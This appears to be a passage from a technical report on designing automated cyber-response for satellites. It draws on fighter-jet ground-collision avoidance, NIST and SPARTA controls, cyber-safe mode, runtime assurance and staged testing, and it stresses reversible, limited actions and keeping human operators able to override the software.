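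It would be better to send the second person the data without the software's conclusion. ECSS already requires each anomaly report to include the input data that triggered it. Until SpaceCOP's reports include similar evidence, an approver would have little to check a recommendation against.

Software would not necessarily judge better, as the human defenders' results in the Swedish cyber range suggest. People seem to be good at telling real alarms from false ones when there are few alarms and the evidence is in front of them.

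### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a useful comparison because it acts without a person's approval, has a long service record and can be overridden by a person. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

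The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does this at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor called over the radio three times. The system pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If it had needed the pilot's approval, it would have failed because the pilot was unconscious. Similarly, a satellite between ground station passes cannot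 reach an operator to approve an action.

The designers' priorities were unusual for a safety system. Hobbs and colleagues group the system's requirements under "Do No Harm" and "Do Not Interfere", and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. That ranking makes sense after the six earlier systems, because pilots who find the protection annoying will turn it off. Test pilots' trust depended partly on avoiding nuisance activations and partly on whether the automatic pull-up resembled what they would have done.

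*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive activation, and a good activation as "timely and aggressive". The system avoids nuisances by waiting until the last moment to act. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then, so one who hasn't is very probably unaware or unable to act. A strong pull-up makes up for the lost time.

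The results are good, although they measure some things better than others:

- Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. At about 16 pull-ups a flight, the testers must have provoked most of them. The tests therefore show that the manoeuvre works, with a failure rate probably below 0.2%, but not how often it starts needlessly.
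- Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and says it is on more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s. An earlier forecast was nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life.
- AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that come from flying into the ground. This estimate comes from the laboratory that helped develop it.

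Lockheed Martin gives no rate of unwanted activations in service, so the public record does not confirm that the system met its highest priority. Continued demand is indirect evidence that it did. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

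A ground-collision system can prevent most crashes and still have a high nuisance rate. Researchers tested another such system in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented 98.5% of crashes. When they ran it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, mostly around airports.

### What a spacecraft lacks by comparison

A pilot on board an aircraft can override a mistaken automatic pull-up within a second or so, but a satellite's operators may not learn of a mistaken response until hours later, when they can only begin a recovery.

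The fighter's manoeuvre also ends by itself, returning control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe. A false activation normally causes only a few seconds of unwanted climbing. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it keeps control until some release condition is met. Safe mode is latched by design, because ECSS requires the ground to control the recovery, and a false activation can waste hours or days.

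The trigger is different too. Software can calculate when an aircraft will hit the ground from a map and the aircraft's speed and direction. A spacecraft's software usually cannot tell how close an intruder is to doing damage, so it can rarely wait until the last moment to respond. Its designers also cannot easily repeat the response 1,670 times in flight, and an attacker, unlike the ground, can learn what sets it off.

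The method transfers best where an attack has a physical effect that engineers can predict. If a malicious command is speeding up a reaction wheel, the software can calculate when the wheel will reach its limit, wait for an operator to answer while there is still time, and intervene only when time runs out. It would not need to determine whether the cause was an intruder, a software fault or a worn bearing.

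## Limiting the action and making it reversible

When there is no time for a person to approve a response, one way to limit the damage from a wrong one is to restrict the software to reversible actions. An action is reversible if operators or the spacecraft can undo it within a known time, by a means that the action does not disable. Blocking one of several ground stations for a day is reversible, but revoking the only key is not. Refusing a command to close a thruster valve is also irreversible, because accepting the command later does not recover the fuel lost while the valve was open.

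Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from design rules, engineering papers and simulations. A few teams have flown related safeguards on spacecraft steered by AI, but no public flight test has applied them to a cyber-response.

### Starting with the mildest action

SI-4(7), a control in the US government's NIST 800-53 catalogue, covers automated responses to suspicious events. It requires an organisation to notify its incident responders and take "organization-defined least-disruptive actions to terminate suspicious events" (reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *SI-4(7)*). Under the accompanying guidance, these actions "include initiating requests for human responses" (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-4(7) Automated Response To Suspicious Events*). A satellite that alerts its operators and waits could therefore satisfy the control, if the organisation had chosen that action.

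Another control, SI-7(5), applies when software detects unauthorised changes to critical files. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists reversing the change, halting the system and raising an alert as possible responses. Halting a satellite's pointing software can drain its batteries, so a mission would need to choose the response file by file.

Hammadeh, Lüdtke and Felderer, in *Securing Space Systems*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, work through an attack on the program that handles incoming commands. The attacker sends more data than a memory buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites a "canary", a known value placed next to the buffer as a warning. The response has four steps:

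1. The software stops the affected program.
2. It restarts the program in a clean state.
3. It logs the event.
4. If the event happens again, the onboard computer enters safe mode until the ground can intervene.

They argue that false alarms may disrupt operations more than an attack would, and that any response that risks shutting down the satellite is unacceptable. However, their fourth step stops the mission, and a harmless software bug that overwrote the canary twice would trigger it.

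Some ordinary fault handling already works in steps. When NASA's Carruthers observatory exceeds a critical limit, it first turns towards the Sun and rolls slowly, according to *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026). It switches off its payload and enters safe mode only if necessary. Stopping at the first step keeps the payload on, which avoids the kind of temperature change that disturbed Kepler's measurements after its camera switched off.

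For small satellites, *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CubeSat Missions* (2026) proposes pre-authorised actions such as limiting the rate of commands, isolating a subsystem and entering safe mode. A rate limit is particularly mild because it slows a flood of commands while letting through the few that operators normally send.

Having several steps helps only if the software picks a suitable one. In *Resilience Through Escalation*, Boumeftah, McKenzie-Picot and colleagues (2025) simulated a jammed satellite with four levels of operation, from normal service to a minimal emergency state. They ran 5,000 simulations for each of three ways of moving between levels.

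| How the satellite changed level | Ended in normal service | Ended degraded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 23.4% | 52.4% | 24.2% |
| Probabilities adjusted to the strength of the jamming | 35.1% | 47.7% | 17.2% |
| Usually the step with the best value after costs | 82.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

The third method did much better, but it depended on values and costs that the researchers set. The simulated satellite was actually being jammed, so the results do not show how often a satellite would move down a level for no reason.

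### Restrictions that expire

A restriction with an expiry time ends by itself unless someone renews it. If software wrongly blocks a ground station for 12 hours, the operators can use the station again when the block expires, even if they never discover the cause. An expiry time is most useful when the block also prevents the operators from sending the command to lift it.

The right length for a restriction depends on the contact schedule. In the earlier example of a satellite with five passes a day, the longest interval between the start of one pass and the next is 10 hours and 25 minutes. A 12-hour restriction would therefore always last until operators could examine the alarm and renew the restriction if necessary. If the restriction blocked their only station, they would need a second station or a reserve channel to renew it.

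An expiry time gives little protection if the response software can renew the restriction by itself, because a stuck sensor could keep triggering renewals. Requiring a ground command for renewal prevents this, but a real intruder could then wait for the restriction to end. An attacker who can change the spacecraft's clock might also end the restriction early or prolong it, so the timer should use a separate hardware counter that keeps running through a restart.

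Some restrictions should not expire. If software has revoked a stolen key, letting the key work again after 12 hours would readmit the thief.

### Confirming the alarm independently

Before taking a drastic action, software can check the alarm against evidence from another source. The Aerospace Corporation's *Attacks on critical software subsystems* includes a SPARTA requirement to check a "functionally independent parameter" before any sequence that performs a hazardous action or removes a safety block. The aim is to keep an attacker from causing the action by manipulating a single value. The requirement covers hazardous sequences in general, which could include an automatic restart or shutdown.

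Suppose a detector misfires on one check in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and produces 53 false alarms a year. A second, independent check that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20 would cut false responses to fewer than three a year. If it also confirmed 90% of real attacks, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.2% before the check to about 3% after it, just above the earlier example's 2% threshold for restarting a computer.

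The second source can be a physical model instead of a sensor of the same kind. When a reaction wheel speeds up, the spacecraft must turn the other way. If a small satellite has a moment of inertia of 10 kilogram-metres squared and its wheel gains 0.5 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, the satellite should turn at about 3 degrees a second. A gyroscope that shows no rotation suggests the wheel has not sped up.

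This safeguard fails if both sources share a weakness, for example if an intruder can forge both readings or if both rely on a faulty estimate like the one that misled Hitomi's software. A model can also go out of date, as when extending a boom changes the spacecraft's moment of inertia.

Designers also have to decide what the software does when the second source sends no data. If the software refuses to act without confirmation, an attacker can block the defence by disabling one sensor, but if it acts anyway, a broken sensor removes the safeguard. A compromise is to let the software take only mild actions until the source returns.

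### Critical phases and repeated responses

SPARTA also requires software to accept hazardous commands only after prerequisite checks. The same rule can apply to commands from the automated defence. For example, the software could accept a restart command only when no engine burn is in progress, while the defence could still keep logs and refuse unrelated commands during a burn.

If the response software relies on a single stored flag to identify a critical phase such as a burn, an intruder can disable the strongest responses by setting the flag. A flag left set by mistake after the burn also disables them. The software could instead check whether the thruster valves are open and an accelerometer measures thrust, and it could re-enable the strongest responses after the longest planned burn time.

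A limit on repeated responses stops restart loops. If each restart takes two minutes and the software allows three a day, restarts can take up at most six minutes a day. The restart count has to be stored in memory that survives a restart, because otherwise every restart would reset it to zero and the loop would never end.

The action taken when the limit is reached matters more than the limit itself. Hammadeh and colleagues would have the spacecraft enter safe mode after a repeated event, which is reasonable when there is strong evidence of an attack. If the evidence is weak, the repetition may only mean that a sensor is stuck, so it is safer to suspend the rule that keeps firing, leave the others running and report the problem. Because an attacker could use decoys to get a useful rule suspended, the software should stop the rule from acting but keep its alarms.

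### A command path that no response can close

Operators can recover from most mistakes if they can still send a command. At least one receiver, its antenna and a reserve key should therefore be outside the response software's control. If a mission controls a critical function only through software, SPARTA requires functionally independent ways to command it. It also requires at least one independent command for certain operator shutdowns.

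The path can still fail by accident. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* examines a satellite whose decryption unit has broken, so that it rejects every command, including the one that would fix it. The timer described earlier may leave the satellite out of control for too long, while an unauthenticated rescue command lets anyone use the same route. The paper proposes a delayed version of the rescue command:

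1. The satellite receives a request to fall back to a simpler mode and starts a countdown.
2. It reports the request to the ground.
3. If the operators did not send the request, they cancel it.
4. If no cancellation arrives before the countdown ends, the satellite falls back.

The countdown gives operators time to veto the request. With a countdown of zero, the method is the same as the immediate rescue command. A longer countdown gives operators more time to notice a forgery but leaves a satellite that is really broken stranded for longer. To misuse the method, an attacker would have to forge the request and block either the satellite's report or the operators' cancellation until the countdown ended. The paper describes a fully coordinated attack of this kind as highly unlikely, because forging messages is easier than blocking them.

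The proposal assumes a constellation that can relay messages between satellites at any time. A satellite with one ground station would need a countdown of more than ten hours. The paper's simulations test the reliability of the decryption units but not the countdown.

In one version of the design, the simpler mode accepts unprotected commands, which conflicts with SPARTA's rules for cyber-safe mode. Another version falls back to a preset key, which is safer because an outsider who forced the change would still not have the key. The preset key would also help operators whose own defence had revoked their keys by mistake.

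### The rules for cyber-safe mode

Cyber-safe mode is the strongest response in SPARTA that still aims to be reversible. The main design rules fit together as a sequence:

- **Entry:** The spacecraft enters the mode by itself or on an authorised command, when conditions that the mission has defined indicate a credible threat to the platform.
- **Software:** It shuts down or isolates nonessential functions and starts from a "gold" copy, after checking that the copy came from an approved supplier and that nobody has changed it.
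- **Storage:** Hardware protects the copy from changes.
- **Access:** Authentication and encryption stay on.
- **Exit:** Authorised commands can restore the spacecraft, which then rebuilds its functions and replans its work around whatever equipment still works.

Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest building the mode in the Core Flight System as a reduced set of trusted programs. This would stop a rogue program that a supplier had added to the normal software, unless the program was also in the gold copy. Verification only checks that a copy matches the approved version, so it cannot reveal an implant that was already in that version.

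SPARTA's entry conditions are less consistent. The current definition requires a credible threat, but under an accompanying requirement the spacecraft must recover to a known cyber-safe state "when an anomaly is detected". The stated rationale is that communication delays make autonomous action essential. If a mission applied this requirement literally with the detector in the earlier illustration, a healthy satellite would recover to that state 53 times a year. A mission that copies the requirements into a contract should define which anomalies trigger recovery.

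Recovery rules can conflict too. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CubeSat Missions* recommends rollback protection, which prevents a spacecraft from returning to an older software version with known flaws. Hammadeh and colleagues recommend rolling back to a verified image when an update fails its checks. A spacecraft that applied the first rule without exceptions might not be able to follow the second. Designers could allow the old version to run only in cyber-safe mode, where few programs are active and the checks on commands still apply.

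Safe mode's limited abilities can be a safeguard. *SPARTA Countermeasure Utilization & Prioritization* (Bailey, 2025) gives the example of safe-mode software that cannot execute precision manoeuvres. An intruder who got into that mode could do less, but the operators might have to take the spacecraft out of safe mode to avoid a collision.

### Joining cyber-response to fault management

When security software and fault management work separately and undo each other's actions, the conflict can escalate. If fault management keeps restarting a reaction wheel that the security software keeps halting, it may eventually mark the wheel as failed and switch to thrusters. The spacecraft then burns fuel and loses the use of a healthy wheel, even though both programs followed their rules.

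Integrating cyber-response with fault management prevents conflicts between them by sending every proposed action through one decision-maker that tracks what both have done. The Aerospace Corporation requires this integration because fault management already has its own detection and response system on board. It defines "safe countermeasures" as those compatible with fault management, "to avoid unintended effects or fratricide on the system". Fratricide here means that one of the spacecraft's protections damages something another is meant to protect.

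A countermeasure can be compatible with fault management and still be the wrong response to a false alarm. An older version of SPARTA described the ideal response as trapping attackers, convincing them that they had succeeded and tracing them. The current version puts vehicle safety and continued operations first, and allows deception only when it poses no unacceptable risk to the mission.

The serious drawback of integration is that one software error or intrusion can affect both the detector and fault management if they share memory, data and a decision-maker. An intruder who broke into the detector could use fault management's authority to switch units off, or stop it from responding to a real fault. SPARTA also includes requirements for independent critical threads, so that no single credible event can corrupt more than one, and for physical isolation of tools that protect the spacecraft's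 internal boundaries.

Designers can run the cyber detector separately from fault management and still coordinate their responses. The detector would send requests through an interface that accepts only a short, fixed list of actions, such as "isolate the camera". Fault management would check each request against the spacecraft's state and refuse it if another protection needed the same unit. A compromised detector could then make false requests, but only for actions on the list. An error in fault management's decision code would still affect both cyber and fault responses, so that code should be as small and well tested as possible.

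### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance places a simple, trusted check between a complex controller and the spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways for the check to intervene. When a switching check predicts a violation, it replaces the controller's command with one from a backup. A filtering check changes the command only as much as necessary.

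*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) gives the mathematics. Let x be the spacecraft's state, u_des the command the controller wants and u_b the backup command. The switching check sends u_des if the next state it would produce is inside a defined safe set, and u_b otherwise. The filtering check sends the command u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

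Each function BC_i is zero or more while the command stays within one limit. If a wheel with a limit of 6,000 revolutions a minute is turning at 5,800 and the controller commands an increase of 500, a switching check might reject the command and hold the wheel's speed, while a filtering check would allow an increase of 200.

A switching check usually handles only one or a few limits, and Hobbs and colleagues say it can be more conservative. Checks that can adjust only the target direction, not the motor commands, also tend to intervene when it isn't strictly necessary.

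Runtime assurance could enforce physical limits, such as a wheel's top speed, on commands from any source. It could also check the response software's actions and block any that would switch off the last receiver or leave the batteries too low to last until the next contact.

The method works only for limits that engineers can write down and measure. No limit on speed or battery charge would stop an intruder from copying data. The check also needs correct information about the spacecraft's state, so a false sensor reading can make it fail even if its logic has been proven correct.

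A check can also take control and never give it back. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) found in simulation that a safe hold that latches can suppress a controller capable of recovering by itself. In Shojaei's alternative, the check steps in if the controller misses a statistical deadline for recovery. The controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the check still caught cases in which the controller did not recover. For cyber-response, a deadline would suit damage that builds up slowly, such as a draining battery, better than an attack that finishes in seconds.

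### Tests on spacecraft

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports that researchers first tried runtime assurance for spacecraft inspection in a laboratory, using small drones to imitate the motion of satellites at reduced scale. The team added a second check to each drone to keep the laboratory itself safe.

The US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned controller to move Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. The robot would return to its standard controller if its position or orientation errors grew too large, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*. This safeguard required a working backup and a simple measurement, and a satellite's pointing system could also provide both.

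SmallSat News (2026) reported that a satellite in a commercial test carried out 189 commands that Shield AI's Hivemind software had generated and a separate safety program, Sedaro's SAFE, had approved. The test showed that the safety check can run in orbit without stopping useful work, but not how it would handle a dangerous command.

The most detailed results come from a neural network that steered a CubeSat in orbit. AFRL (2026) announced the flight in July and said that the safety systems ran in "shadow mode": they recorded how they would have responded but did not intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flight, in which the network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

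About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came too close to the target direction. The network turned the sensor away and gave up the target, as its designers intended. A watchdog monitor, which estimates how well the network will perform, had shown a decline from about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier.

The warning was correct, but switching to another controller in response could have been a mistake, because the network was right to put the Sun limit first. A cyber detector can likewise be correct that an event is unusual when the event does not call for intervention. Hobbs and colleagues left the full results for the intervening checks to later work, so it is not yet known from this flight how often those checks would have overridden the network unnecessarily.

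### Testing before granting authority

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the real flight processor, and eight that added other spacecraft hardware. In each test, the software's decisions changed the simulated spacecraft, which affected what the software had to respond to next. In the processor tests, the team found an error in the calculation of pointing commands and found that the software was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them.

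Response software needs tests of the same kind. A restart changes the data that the detector receives next, so a test that only replays recorded alarms cannot reveal a restart loop. Engineers should also inject harmless faults, such as a stuck sensor, and count the responses. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet added faulty sensors or actuators to their hardware tests.

For tests with real electronics, The Aerospace Corporation recommends an isolated flatsat, a bench replica of the spacecraft. It advises erasing the test network after each software release and reloading the approved version, so that malicious code cannot pass from one round of tests to the next.

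The next stage is a report-only trial in orbit. The response software runs on the real spacecraft and records each action it would have taken, but it cannot act. Operators then investigate every recorded action and count the unnecessary ones. The record should include what the spacecraft was doing and whether a safeguard would have blocked the action. One SPARTA requirement is a cyber "black box" to preserve such evidence, and its guidance suggests that 30 days of data may be enough.

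Such a trial tests the triggers under real conditions, but a trial in which the software proposes no action proves little, for the same statistical reason as a detector that raises no alarms. If the software proposes no restart in 90 days, the true rate could still be about 12 a year, and after a year without one it could still be three. Operators could accept that uncertainty for an action that takes two minutes, but not for safe mode. They could therefore give the software authority over one action at a time, beginning with the mildest, and return an action to report-only mode after a major software update.

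Report-only trials, in which the software proposes actions without carrying them out, do not test the actions themselves. A trial may show that the software proposes a restart at a sensible time, but not whether the computer would restart correctly. Operators can test that by commanding the restart themselves while in contact with the spacecraft.

### One false alarm in two designs

A hypothetical low-orbit satellite has one ground station and four reaction wheels, of which it needs three. One pass over the station ends at 13:45, and the next begins at midnight. At 14:00 the speed sensor on one wheel fails and reports a sudden jump that no command explains. The detector raises an alarm for possible tampering.

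| Time | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The software halts the healthy wheel | The gyroscope shows no matching rotation, so the software leaves the wheel on and refuses unscheduled wheel commands for 12 hours |
| 14:01 to 14:10 | The sensor is still stuck, and the software restarts the computer three times | Fault management marks the sensor as failed and estimates the wheel's speed from its motor commands |
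| 14:10 to 14:13 | The software switches to the backup computer, which raises the same alarm | The satellite continues its mission |
| 14:13 | The satellite enters safe mode and blocks the station that sent its last wheel command | The detector keeps logging the alarm but takes no further action |
| Midnight | Operators make contact, but the satellite refuses their commands | Operators read the record, find the broken sensor and change the rule |
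| 02:00 | The satellite is still in safe mode, and the block has no end date | The refusal of unscheduled wheel commands expires |

In the first design, the operators have to borrow another ground station before they can start the recovery, whereas in the second the false alarm takes up some storage and a few minutes of their time.

The second design would do worse against a well-prepared intruder. Someone who actually sped up the wheel and forged the gyroscope's readings would get past the confirmation test, and the software would leave the wheel running. A runtime check on wheel speed could still stop the wheel at its limit, unless the intruder had forged that reading too.
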